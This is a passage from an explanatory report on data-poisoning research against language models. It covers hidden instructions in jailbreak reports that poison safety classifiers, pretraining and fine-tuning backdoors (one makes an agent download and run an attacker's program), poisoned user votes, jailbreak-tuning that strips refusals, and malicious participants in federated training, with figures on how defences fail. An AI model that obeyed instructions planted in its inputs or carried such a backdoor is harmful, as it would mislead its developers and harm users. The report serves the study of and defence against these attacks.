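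This experiment covered all three steps from prompt to downstream harm, while the studies of hidden instructions in résumés, reviews and exam answers covered only the first.

Huang and colleagues simulated a production system. Their paper does not describe a real incident, and they did not attack Anthropic's classifiers or any other company's live service. Before publication, they informed the organisations they thought might be directly affected, and those organisations approved the paper's release.

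The simulated attacker could submit jailbreaks but could not alter the harmless training samples or any labels. Each submission also had to look genuine. A language model acting as judge rated 97% of the poisoned submissions harmful, compared with 90% of ordinary jailbreaks from the same collection. It rated about 88% of the poisoned submissions as keeping the original harmful aim, compared with 89% of the ordinary jailbreaks. The judge assessed only the text, so these figures do not measure how many would have worked against a live model.

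For the classifier, the researchers used the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4. Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models wrote the variants, because the GPT and Claude models they considered refused the task. The 6,000 training samples consisted of:

- 3,000 variants, covering three jailbreak strategies with 1,000 variants each
- 3,000 harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT

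The researchers had 300 original jailbreaks for each strategy and let the attacker replace some of the examples for one strategy. With 18 poisoned submissions, the calculation is:

variants per submission = 1,000 / 300 ≈ 3.33

poisoned samples = 18 × 3.33 ≈ 60

poisoning rate = 60 / 6,000 = 1%

The system used each submission three or four times, so 18 submissions could account for 54 to 72 samples, or 0.9% to 1.2% of the total. Fewer samples were actually poisoned because the variant writer did not always follow the hidden instructions.

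The eighteen false reports make up 6% of the examples for that strategy and 2% of all 900 original jailbreaks. If a developer collected many more genuine reports but wrote the same total number of variants, each false report would have less influence. Each would have more influence for a new strategy with few known examples. In Peng and colleagues' main test, a single jailbreak was the source of all 1,000 attempted variants for its strategy. Huang and colleagues write in their closing remarks that one submission can expand into hundreds of poisoned samples. That is possible in a system like Peng and colleagues', but in Huang and colleagues' own experiment the number was three or four.

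### False alarms for ordinary users

The most precise attacks targeted the format of a request. Huang and colleagues presented harmless exam questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, in five formats. They then repeated the test with science questions from GPQA, which was not a source of the poisoned samples. The poisoning rate was 1%.

| Targeted format | False alarms on that format, MMLU | False alarms on that format, GPQA | Highest rate on any other format, MMLU |
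|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 90.5% | 85.3% | 2.0% |
| Multiple choice | 100% | 100% | 23.2% |
| JSON | 100% | 98.2% | 7.7% |
| HTML | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |
| YAML | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |

JSON and YAML are common data formats for software, and HTML is the language of web pages. A classifier retrained without the poisoned submissions raised almost no false alarms on any of the five formats. The similar GPQA results suggest that the poisoned classifier had learned to react to the format rather than to particular questions. These false alarms could disable any program that always sends its requests as JSON, but people typing into a chat window would notice nothing.

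Attacks that targeted a single subject were less consistent. With 1% poisoning, the false-alarm rate was 98% for professional law, 96% for econometrics, 75% for international law, 73% for machine learning and 47% for high-school biology. The rate averaged 77.8% for the targeted subjects and 4.7% for the others. Poisoning aimed at econometrics also caused false alarms in other quantitative subjects, whereas the effects of the two attacks on law stayed fairly narrow.

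An attacker could also harm a competitor by targeting its product's name. When Huang and colleagues targeted ChatGPT, the classifier blocked 95–98% of harmless requests that mentioned it. The effect on other names depended on how they trained the classifier. In one run, it blocked fewer than 12% of requests that mentioned Claude or Gemini. In another, with different training settings, an attack on Gemini also caused the classifier to block 56% of requests about ChatGPT and 47% of those about Claude. A language model wrote these test requests, which were more alike than real users' questions would be, so attacks may affect other names less in practice.

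The hidden instructions caused most of the effect. When the attacker worked the target name into the jailbreaks without trying to control the variant writer, the false-alarm rate was only 6% to 9.5%. Keeping the variant writer from following instructions in a submission should therefore prevent most of the damage from such attacks.

The figures for general requests are less clear. The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of up to 88% with 1% poisoning. The detailed results give 39–50% with 5% poisoning, measured on four collections of harmless requests, compared with 0.8–3.2% for a classifier retrained on clean data. These figures are hard to reconcile, because more poisoning should not cause fewer false alarms. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Huang and colleagues tested five poisoning rates between 1% and 16.7%, so the 88% may come from one of the higher rates, and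 the 39–50% range is safer to use.

An attack at that level also needs much more access. A 5% poisoning rate requires 90 poisoned submissions, which is 30% of the examples for the chosen strategy. At 16.7%, the attacker supplies every variant of that strategy.

Broad damage would be easy to notice. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic and required 23% more computation, which together limited its practical use. A developer would refuse to release a classifier that blocked 39% of harmless requests, or would quickly withdraw it.

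Narrow damage could last longer. Suppose one request in 1,000 concerns professional law and a poisoned classifier blocks 98% of them. The overall refusal rate rises by:

0.001 × 0.98 = 0.00098, or about 0.1 percentage points

A developer might mistake this increase for normal variation, even though lawyers could hardly use the service. If one request in 100 were about law, the increase would be about one percentage point, which is more than twice the 0.38% refusal rate and would be easy to notice.

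False alarms caused by poisoning may also be hard to recognise in subjects where developers already expect some false alarms. Anthropic designed Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block some harmless requests as a "safety margin", and made that margin wider than for earlier models. If poisoning caused the classifiers to block more harmless security questions, users and staff might attribute the change to this policy. A developer might also respond to complaints by making the classifier less strict, which would let more real jailbreaks through.

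Huang and colleagues found that poisoned submissions could also make the classifier miss more jailbreaks and other harmful requests. In the results highlighted in their abstract, the miss rate was as high as 96%.

### Screening submissions and protecting the variant writer

Huang and colleagues tested two defences. In the first, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, screened each submission before the variant writer received it. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The miss rate varied by attack, reaching 18.5% for the attack on multiple-choice questions and 24.1% for one on coding requests.

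At the average rate, about two of 18 poisoned submissions would get through the screen, enough for six or seven training samples, or roughly 0.1% of the total. The researchers did not report retraining a classifier on the data that passed the screen, so the effect of those samples is unknown. An attacker could also get more samples through by sending more submissions, unless the developer limited how many each contributor could make.

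Removing only the hidden instructions worked badly. Of the submissions that the screen correctly flagged, the cleaning step deleted 35% entirely and left traces of the attack in 56%. Discarding every flagged submission would be simpler. The developer would lose little if a discarded report described a common strategy, since it would have other examples, but a wrongly discarded report could be the only warning of a new jailbreak.

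The second defence replaced the variant writer with Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. The model did not follow the hidden instructions, and the false-alarm rate for professional law fell from 98% to 0%. Huang and colleagues tested this defence only on that subject.

They suspect that a specialised model would write less useful variants than a leading general-purpose one. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that the difference may be modest. Their main results came from an ordinary Llama model of the same size. Replacing the weakest model they tried for writing variants with the strongest reduced the remaining attack success rate by about 40%, while writing more variants reduced it by almost 90%. But those experiments used older jailbreaks, and training a model to resist injection might change how well it imitates an attack.

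Neither defence was tested against an attacker who adapted to it. Huang and colleagues used fixed, handwritten instructions and describe their results as a lower bound on what attackers can do. They cite research in which stronger attacks got past SecAlign and several detectors, and they believe an automated search could find instructions that hijack any variant writer. They did not test this, but it is plausible, since rewritten attacks also got past a memory defence for some of the models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested.

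A developer could also check the variants. In the false-alarm attacks, the poisoned samples are harmless requests labelled unsafe, so a separate judge might identify many of them as mislabelled. The existing safety classifier is not enough alone, because the most valuable variants are the jailbreaks it fails to detect. Huang and colleagues discuss filtering the variants but do not report testing it. They warn that a strict definition of a harmful variant could remove the variety that makes rapid response work.

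It would also help if the developer tested the new classifier on harmless requests before release and reported the results separately for each subject and format. In the simulation, the researchers trained the classifier until it recognised at least 90% of the held-out jailbreaks for every strategy. A test made up only of jailbreaks cannot detect false alarms, and an average over general requests can hide false alarms confined to one subject or format. When Huang and colleagues poisoned the classifier against coding requests from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair, it blocked all of them but none of the general WildChat requests.

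Adding more harmless data is a weaker remedy. Half of the training set was already harmless requests, and the attack on general requests succeeded even though its poisoned samples came from the same collection as those requests. Huang and colleagues estimate that harmless samples would have to outnumber the rest by orders of magnitude, which could slow the retraining that rapid response depends on.

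## Whether bad samples are diluted or passed on in later training

According to the dilution argument, damage like that done to the jailbreak detectors should be rare, because a few bad samples among millions should hardly change what a model learns. A poisoned model that writes training data for another model should also rarely reproduce the poison, because most of the questions it answers are about unrelated topics.

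With n_p poisoned samples and n_c clean ones, the poisoning rate is:

ρ = n_p / (n_p + n_c)

If clean data dilutes bad samples, damage should fall as the number of clean samples (n_c) grows, even if the number of bad samples (n_p) stays the same. Testing this properly means adding clean data while holding n_p fixed. Many experiments instead fix the size of the training set and vary the fraction of bad samples (ρ), which changes n_p as well.

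### Synthetic data from a poisoned model

In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether a poisoned model passes on poisoned content in its answers. They fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 4,000 or 5,000 samples, 2% of them poisoned. They then asked the model ordinary questions from the same public collections and measured the infection rate, the share of answers that contained the attacker's content.

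With existing attacks, almost no poisoned content reached the synthetic data. The paper's text gives an infection rate below 0.1%, although its tables show rates from 0% to 1.1%. The poisoning had worked, since 13 of the 15 ordinary backdoors succeeded at least 84% of the time when the trigger was present, but the questions rarely drew out the poisoned behavior. In each of three public collections, which together hold more than 4.3 million questions, at most 0.24% of the questions concerned the poisoned subjects. Liang and colleagues argue that even a poisoning rate of 40% would not help the attacker, who does not choose the questions.

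They then designed an attack meant to spread. It placed the attacker's text inside otherwise ordinary answers, so the model learned to add that text whatever the question.

| Attacker's goal | Infection rate, existing attacks | Infection rate, attacks built to spread |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for a chosen politician | 0–0.20% | 1.3–85.6% |
| A false mathematical fact | 0.22–1.10% | 0.2–62.4% |
| Recommending a chosen company | 0.02–0.06% | 0.4–87.8% |
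| Backdoor: answering harmful requests | 0–0.12% | 22.0–66.7% |
| Backdoor: negative replies | 0–0.45% | 53.0–70.8% |
| Backdoor: refusing ordinary requests | 0–0.40% | 26.3–78.7% |

The ranges cover different versions of each attack. In most versions the infection rate was far above the original 2%, so poisoned samples made up a larger share of the next model's training data than of the first model's. Liang and colleagues report that models trained on this synthetic data showed the attacker's behaviour about as often as the first model did.

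An attack that spreads this well is also easier to notice. If 58% of synthetic answers contain the attacker's text, someone who reads ten at random has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of seeing it in none of them. An automatic filter that looked for sudden changes in the text's predictability caught 87% of the crudest poisoned samples, but it also flagged 14% of clean ones. Blending the attacker's text into its surroundings reduced detection to about 30%. For two of the three goals that did not involve a backdoor, blending also cut the infection rate, from about 58% to 23% and from 57% to 14%.

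In subliminal learning, a "student" model acquires a trait from a "teacher" model's output even though the output is unrelated to that trait. Reading the answers would not reveal such a trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a teacher's preference for dolphins passed to a student through faithful paraphrases of unrelated text. The student's preference rose by 19.1 percentage points, and by 18.1 points when the paraphrased text contradicted the preference.

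This effect seems to occur only under narrow conditions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that researchers have not observed it when teacher and student come from different base models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. The shop's classifier is a different model from the one that labels its posts, so it is unlikely to pick up a hidden trait this way.

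### False facts from users' votes

Companies also train models on the votes users give to answers. Rando and Tramèr's poisoned comparisons were an early attack on this kind of feedback. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) note that in studies of poisoned preference data from 2023 and 2024, the attacker typically controls both the prompt and the answer. An ordinary user can only write prompts and vote on the model's replies.

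Hillel and colleagues tested a weaker attacker who needs no jailbreak. The attacker is a user who gets the model to produce a false statement some of the time and votes for it when it appears.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 feedback samples, 200 of which were poisoned. Before training, the model chose a false statement about an invented creature over a true one 5% of the time. After training, it chose the false statement 51% of the time, or 65% when the attacker's prompts had also included the question itself. Its score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed.

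The team also tested dilution directly, using false financial news. With 100 poisoned samples among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% with none. The model was unreliable on such questions even without poisoning, but a 1% poisoning rate raised its rate of false choices by 39 percentage points.

The votes had much less effect on answers in the model's own words. With up to 2,000 poisoned samples in a set of 5,000, the model returned to its original answers about the invented creatures and the financial news. With 5,000 in a set of 10,000, it repeated the poisoned content in 16% of answers. When the researchers wrote the false statements about the creatures directly into the training data, which a user could not do, the model repeated them in 93% of such answers.

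Insecure code was an exception. With only 200 poisoned samples, the model wrote the unsafe pattern in 60% of open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows than to teach it a new fact that contradicts its earlier learning. The training method also mattered. With another common method, the shift was only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. The paper calls these results comparable, but they are far smaller.

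The attack could therefore plausibly change how a model tends to respond, but it is a poor way to insert facts that the model will state unprompted. A commercial service might have millions of votes rather than 10,000, and could limit how many it accepts from one account. Hillel and colleagues tested neither condition.

### Poisoned documents among billions of words

The 250-document study by Souly and colleagues is the clearest test of dilution because it kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the amount of clean text varied. Under the standard training plan, the largest of its 72 models was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the backdoor was no weaker. Training the two smallest sizes on half or twice the usual amount of text also made little difference.

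The same held for fine-tuning, where the backdoor made Llama 3.1 answer harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the attack success rate.

The figure of 250 makes the result from web-scale training seem broader than it is. Making a model output gibberish does little for an attacker beyond rendering it useless on certain inputs. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the study's language-switching backdoor. The study did not examine whether a backdoor from web text survives the safety training that follows.

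In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor meant to make an agent download and run the attacker's program, and followed it through the later stages of training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which were poisoned, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer.

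When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file location in the user's own request, the largest model issued the harmful command for 92.7% of test prompts, and the smaller models did so for 51.9% and 13.1%. These rates count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, which suits an attacker who needs only one failure among many users. When the trigger was a rare string of characters in outside text that the agent read, the largest model's rate was 10.5%.

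Hu and colleagues also lowered the poisoning rate, in single training runs with the rare string. The success rate was 20.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. Because the total amount of text stayed the same, the number of poisoned documents also fell, from about 500,000 to 2,500, so the drop could come from either the smaller share or the smaller number. The results do show that 250 documents are not enough for every kind of backdoor. Souly and colleagues' 250 long documents, with about 420,000 tokens, reliably produced gibberish, while Hu and colleagues' 2,500 short ones, with about 500,000 tokens, only rarely produced the harmful command.

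### What filtering removes

Before any of this matters, the poisoned text has to get into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would do so. They worked with stored copies of pages and posted nothing on real sites. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

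P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013) to get 250 poisoned documents into the final data, which is a lot of work by hand but feasible with a program.

The filters removed about 94% of the pages with poisoned comments for reasons such as length, language and general quality, without detecting the poison itself. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often (7.2%) than pages with poisoned ones (5.5%). These estimates come from one public set of filters, and AI companies may use stricter ones.

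Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. Rewriting would therefore offer some protection against the type of backdoor in the 250-document study, but much less against propaganda written in ordinary sentences.

Later training on clean instructions can weaken such propaganda. Graf and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model so that it would favour one company over a competitor. The model favoured that company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction training, the figures fell to 54.0% and 51.3%. Larger models lost more of the bias than smaller ones, whereas the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiment was strongest in the largest model. A likely reason for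 the difference is that instruction training covers ordinary questions but never includes the backdoor's trigger.

### When the number of bad samples matters more than their share

Training reduces a model's average error over all its samples, which can be written as:

L = (1 − ρ) × L_clean + ρ × L_poison

L_clean and L_poison are the average errors on clean and poisoned samples. If the two kinds of sample require different answers to the same input, the model can't fit both, and the share ρ determines how far its answer shifts toward the poisoned one. If only the poisoned samples contain the trigger, the model can fit both kinds at once. Clean samples then do little to counteract the backdoor, and whether the model learns it depends mainly on whether it is trained on enough poisoned samples. Souly and colleagues suspect that learning the backdoor takes a certain number of successive training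 steps.

A general loss of quality is closer to the case where share matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled fraction of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ρ^a

Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. C and a are positive numbers that depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Adding clean data lowers ρ, so it should reduce the damage. But Halder and colleagues compared models trained on equal amounts of text, so the number of corrupted tokens rose with their share.

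Adding clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for them came from a user called Michael. The model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists that a normal model had written for other users, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

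Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned samples, the task and the name always occur together, so training cannot separate their effects. Clean samples contain the task without the name, and the model then links German to the name. The share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is:

T = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here q measures how closely the clean samples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same task). The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, T is about 3% for 5,000 poisoned samples and no clean ones. Adding 100,000 clean samples of the same task raises T to about 76%, while adding the same number of unrelated samples leaves it at about 3%.

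The experiments mostly agree with the simple model. Replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data reduced the rate of German answers to zero, and with 100,000 clean lists, the attack needed about 500 poisoned ones to work at all. The simple model does not explain why a large enough set of poisoned samples sometimes worked without any clean data. All the language models in the study were small, and the researchers built the poisoned data themselves.

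One of their tests resembles the shop's situation. They taught a small image classifier to label some handwritten digits as 7 when a white patch was present. The classifier applied this rule to other digits with the patch 9.8% of the time. After they added correctly labelled images of the original digits without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%.

In the shop, correctly labelled posts about the targeted product might likewise strengthen the link between the attacker's wording and the wrong label, rather than outweigh the false labels. Nobody has tested this on customer posts.

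### How few samples can undo safety training

Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, measured how easily models learn to comply with harmful requests. The attacker uses a service that lets customers fine-tune a company's model on their own data. The researchers, most of them at FAR.AI, mixed 100 harmful samples with 4,900 harmless ones, a poisoning rate of 2%. In jailbreak-tuning, the harmful samples also contain a jailbreak, which the attacker then uses on the fine-tuned model.

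The strongest version of the attack brought models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic close to the maximum on a scale that combines willingness to answer with how specific and convincing the answer is. Fine-tuning a closed model cost about $50 on average. OpenAI's service and the one that hosted Anthropic's model screened the training data but did not prevent the attack. The models included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, all several generations old.

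In two open models with about 8 billion parameters, as few as 10 harmful samples in 5,000 could remove almost all refusals, depending on the training settings. An auditor who read 100 randomly chosen samples from those 5,000 would have about an 82% chance of missing all 10.

Harmless samples provided some protection. Training Gemini 1.5 Flash on harmful samples alone made it around 50 percentage points more harmful than the 2% mixture did, although the difference was 10–20 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models mostly kept their general knowledge scores, so they could give harmful answers without the large loss of accuracy that some jailbreak prompts cause. The harmfulness scale did not measure whether the answers were correct.

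Murphy and colleagues also found that jailbreaks which worked better as prompts tended to work better in training. This connects the two kinds of attack, but in this case the attacker already controls the training data. The altered copy affects only the people who use it, though its owner could offer it to others or use it to write data for another model.

### How the bad samples get in

These studies support the training view more than the claim that jailbreaks contaminate data. Most start with poisoned samples already in the data, and only a few involve a jailbreak.

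| Study | How bad samples get into training | Part played by a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Already in the first model's training data | None at the start; one backdoor makes the model answer harmful requests |
| Hillel and colleagues | A user's prompts and votes | None |
| Souly and colleagues, web text | Already in the training data | None |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Already in the training data | Jailbroken models wrote the harmful answers |
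| Hu and colleagues | Already in the web text | None |
| Graf and colleagues | Comments on web pages, in simulation | None |
| Clarke and colleagues | Already in the training data | None |
| Murphy and colleagues | The attacker supplies the training data | Part of the harmful samples |

In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, the jailbreak was convenient but not necessary, since an attacker could get the same answers from an open model that has had no safety training. The poisoned updates to jailbreak detectors are a clearer case of a jailbreak prompt entering training, because the developer collects such prompts on purpose.

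## What one malicious participant can do to a jointly trained model

In most studies of poisoned training data, the attacker has to get bad samples into data that somebody else collects. In federated learning, the attacker can join as a participant and train directly on bad samples that the server never sees.

### One round of federated learning

Each round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current shared model to all participants, or to a random selection of them.
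2. Each participant trains its copy for a few steps on its own data.
3. Each participant sends back its new parameters, or the difference from the old ones.
4. The server combines them into a new shared model, which is the starting point for the next round.

The standard aggregation rule, federated averaging, gives each participant a weight in proportion to the size of its dataset:

θ_new = p_1 × θ_1 + p_2 × θ_2 + … + p_K × θ_K

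p_k = N_k / (N_1 + N_2 + … + N_K)

Here K is the number of participants, and participant k sends back parameters θ_k, holds N_k samples, and has weight p_k.

Suppose ten participants hold equal amounts of data, so each has a weight of 0.1, and one of them is malicious. Take a single parameter that makes the model more willing to answer harmful requests when it rises. (In a real model, many parameters share this role.) If the nine honest participants each lower it by 0.01 and the malicious one raises it by 0.20, the shared parameter changes by:

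0.1 × (9 × (−0.01) + 0.20) = 0.1 × 0.11 = +0.011

Averaging reduces the attacker's change to a tenth of its size, but the shared model still moves in the attacker's direction. The honest participants' updates do little to offset this, because their data consists mostly of ordinary requests, and training on them barely changes this parameter. In the next round, all ten participants start from the changed value.

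If the server weights participants by the dataset sizes they report, without checking them, an attacker can gain influence by overstating its size. For example, if a participant with 500 samples claims to have 5,000 and nine others report 500 each, its weight is 5,000 / 9,500, or about 53%.

### Where the harmful training pairs come from

Once a malicious participant has changed the shared parameters, the model may answer harmful requests from anyone, without a jailbreak. The participant controls only a fraction of the training, whereas Murphy and colleagues' attacker altered a separate copy of a model. But the server distributes the jointly trained model to every participant.

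*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes two easy ways for an attacker to get harmful training pairs, which consist of a harmful request and an answer that complies with it. The first is to take them from public data that researchers released to make models safer. In the BeaverTails dataset, for example, people marked answers as safe or unsafe, so an attacker can keep only the unsafe ones. The second is to have a language model write both the requests and the answers.

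That model could be jailbroken, but it does not have to be, as with Souly and colleagues' poisoned samples. Ye and colleagues mainly used Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model. The attack still greatly reduced safety when they replaced it with two other open models, including one its developer describes as "uncensored". The answers do not have to be accurate either, since their purpose is to teach the shared model to comply.

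### How far safety fell in the first experiments

Ye and colleagues simulated ten participants, three of them malicious, jointly training the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Each participant held 500 samples. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked three participants at random. The honest ones trained on real conversations with chatbots, from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The malicious ones trained on unsafe pairs from BeaverTails or on pairs generated by Mistral.

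The researchers then gave the shared model harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, without any jailbreak. They measured the safety of its answers with a search for set phrases, a safety classifier called MD-Judge, and a reward model that predicts how people would rate an answer. The table shows the share of answers that the phrase search and the classifier counted as safe. Helpfulness is a score out of 10 on ordinary questions.

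| Honest data | Attackers' data | Safe by phrase search | Safe by classifier | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | No attack | 82.9% | 66.2% | 4.19 |
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 49.8% | 26.0% | 4.14 |
| LMSYS-Chat | Written by Mistral | 43.3% | 11.4% | 4.19 |
| WildChat | No attack | 79.0% | 43.3% | 4.75 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 38.7% | 12.3% | 4.54 |
| WildChat | Written by Mistral | 30.6% | 5.8% | 4.40 |

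The abstract reports a 70% fall in safety. This must be a relative figure, because the largest absolute fall in the table is about 55 percentage points, from 66.2% to 11.4%. Relative falls on the classifier's measure range from 61% to 87%. The reward model's scores also fell in every case, but helpfulness changed little, so a server operator who tested only helpfulness would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

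Three attackers in ten is a lot. In a separate test with WildChat and BeaverTails, the team varied the number and reported the phrase-search measure:

| Malicious participants out of ten | Safe by phrase search |
|---|---|
| 0 | 79.0% |
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 2 | 36.2% |
| 3 | 38.7% |
| 4 | 34.0% |

A single attacker caused more than half of the damage that four did. Since the server chose three participants per round, this attacker would have taken part in about 30 of the 100 rounds, with a weight of one-third each time. The other 70 or so rounds, which had only honest participants, did not undo the damage.

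The attack also worked with 50 and 100 participants, but the researchers kept the malicious share at 30%. They did not test one attacker among 100, where averaging would reduce the attacker's influence much more.

Jiang and colleagues expected that poisoning language models would require more sophisticated methods. These results count against that expectation for attacks on safety, because the malicious participants followed the normal training procedure and changed only their data. However, safety may have been unusually fragile here, because the researchers appear to have started from the version of Llama 2 without Meta's safety training, so the shared model had to learn to refuse from the honest participants' conversations.

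### A medical model that improved while it lost its refusals

In *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024), Li, Ngai and colleagues started with four models that already had safety training: Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-3.5 Mini and Qwen2.5 7B. Fifteen simulated participants, up to five of them malicious, trained the models to answer medical exam questions or maths problems. The malicious participants again used unsafe pairs from BeaverTails.

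The team compared LoRA with two other methods that train less than 1% of a model's parameters. One, called (IA)³, learns factors that strengthen or weaken signals inside the model, and the other adjusts only the layers that keep those signals within a normal range. Before joint training, every model gave harmful answers to fewer than 4% of harmful requests. With malicious participants, that rate usually passed 70% within 20 rounds under LoRA and typically reached 40–60% under the other two methods. However, LoRA was the only method that consistently improved medical accuracy.

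The paper gives exact figures for Phi-3.5 Mini, which 12 honest and three malicious participants trained with LoRA. In the case below, all the honest participants used medical questions.

| Measure | Before joint training | After joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on medical questions | 56.9% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy on maths problems | 80.0% | 71.1% |
| Harmful answers, AdvBench | 1.3% | 83.5% |
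| Harmful answers, JailbreakBench | 1.3% | 86.0% |

A hospital that tested this model only on medical questions would have concluded that joint training had worked. Testing it on maths might have revealed a problem, because accuracy there fell to 71.1%. The malicious updates probably caused most of that drop, since maths accuracy stayed above 79% in two runs where a defence blocked the attack.

The honest participants' data also affected the outcome. When they all trained on maths instead, the model gave harmful answers to 49.5% of AdvBench requests. When half used medical questions and half used maths, the figure was 77.5%. An OpenAI model judged which answers were harmful, and Li and colleagues call its judgements approximate.

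In another experiment, three malicious participants left after about five rounds. By then, the rate of harmful answers had reached as much as 57% on AdvBench and 65% on JailbreakBench. Several more rounds of medical training by the honest participants barely changed these rates, so expelling an attacker would not restore the model's safety. The medical questions probably included no examples from which the model could relearn when to refuse.

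### Later tests on newer models

Both sets of experiments used models that are now several generations old. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to repeat the attack by Ye and colleagues, with two to five malicious participants out of ten.

When two attackers used BeaverTails and the honest participants used LMSYS-Chat, the share of Llama's answers that MD-Judge rated as safe fell from 75.8% to 20.8%. Five attackers reduced it to 7.7%. Helpfulness did not fall in either case. When the honest participants used WildChat instead, two attackers reduced the safe share from 53.9% to 10.6% and helpfulness from 4.17 to 3.78. Qwen showed the same general pattern.

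It is unclear whether the newer models are more resistant than Llama 2. With three attackers and the same two datasets, WildChat and BeaverTails, Llama 3.1 lost slightly less safety than Llama 2 as measured by the phrase search, but more as measured by the classifier. The training settings also differed. Tao and colleagues confirmed that the problem outlasted Llama 2, but they did not test an attack by only one participant. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 both date from 2024, so the results do not show how today's strongest models would respond.

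Safety can also decline without an attacker. *FedDetox* (2026) describes joint training of small Qwen2.5 models in which some participants unknowingly held unsafe data. The resulting model complied with 44.0% of unsafe prompts. The people running the server therefore cannot assume that a loss of safety was deliberate.

### Lower accuracy instead of lower safety

The attackers in these experiments want a model that works normally but no longer refuses harmful requests. A saboteur might instead want the model to make more mistakes on its ordinary task, whether or not it still refuses such requests. Harmful training pairs are of little use for this, so the saboteur may alter the update directly.

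*Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, May 2026) describes an attack in which a malicious participant studies other participants' updates to learn how changes in different parameters tend to go together. The attacker then searches for an update that increases the shared model's errors but is about as far from the average update, and points in about the same direction, as an honest one.

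The researchers simulated five honest and two malicious participants over 50 rounds. The task was to sort either news articles into four subjects or Yahoo! Answers questions into ten. The table shows how much accuracy the shared model lost.

| Model | Parameters | News articles | Yahoo! questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 67 million | about 10% | about 8.1% |
| Pythia | 160 million | about 26% | about 13% |
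| Qwen2.5 | 500 million | about 5.8% | about 11% |

The attack also made honest participants' own copies of the models up to 22% less accurate, because each round of their training began from the damaged shared model. In one example, the attacked Qwen model classified a report about the sale of an investment business as science and technology, then gave a fluent justification for the wrong label.

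Sorting text by subject is close to what the shop's classifier does, and these small models are a realistic size for that work. But the attacker needs to see some of the honest participants' updates. In an ordinary system, participants send their updates only to the server, so a dishonest shop could not carry out this attack just by joining.

A second result is harder to interpret. *FedLNS* (2026) reports that perplexity rose by 28% under plain averaging as the malicious share increased from zero to 40%. However, in the same experiment, perplexity was about 1,250 without any attack under a different aggregation rule. A model with that perplexity is barely usable, since it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,250 equally likely tokens at every step. The 28% rise may therefore be a poor guide to the damage in a working model.

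A customer of one shop has much less influence than a dishonest shop. If ten shops of equal size train a classifier together, the 60 wrong labels that hidden instructions caused at one shop make up 0.06% of the combined data. So few wrong labels may not noticeably reduce general accuracy, but the classifier could still learn to link the attacker's wording with the wrong label. None of the experiments on joint training starts with a customer's post, so the size of this effect is unknown.

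### A dishonest server

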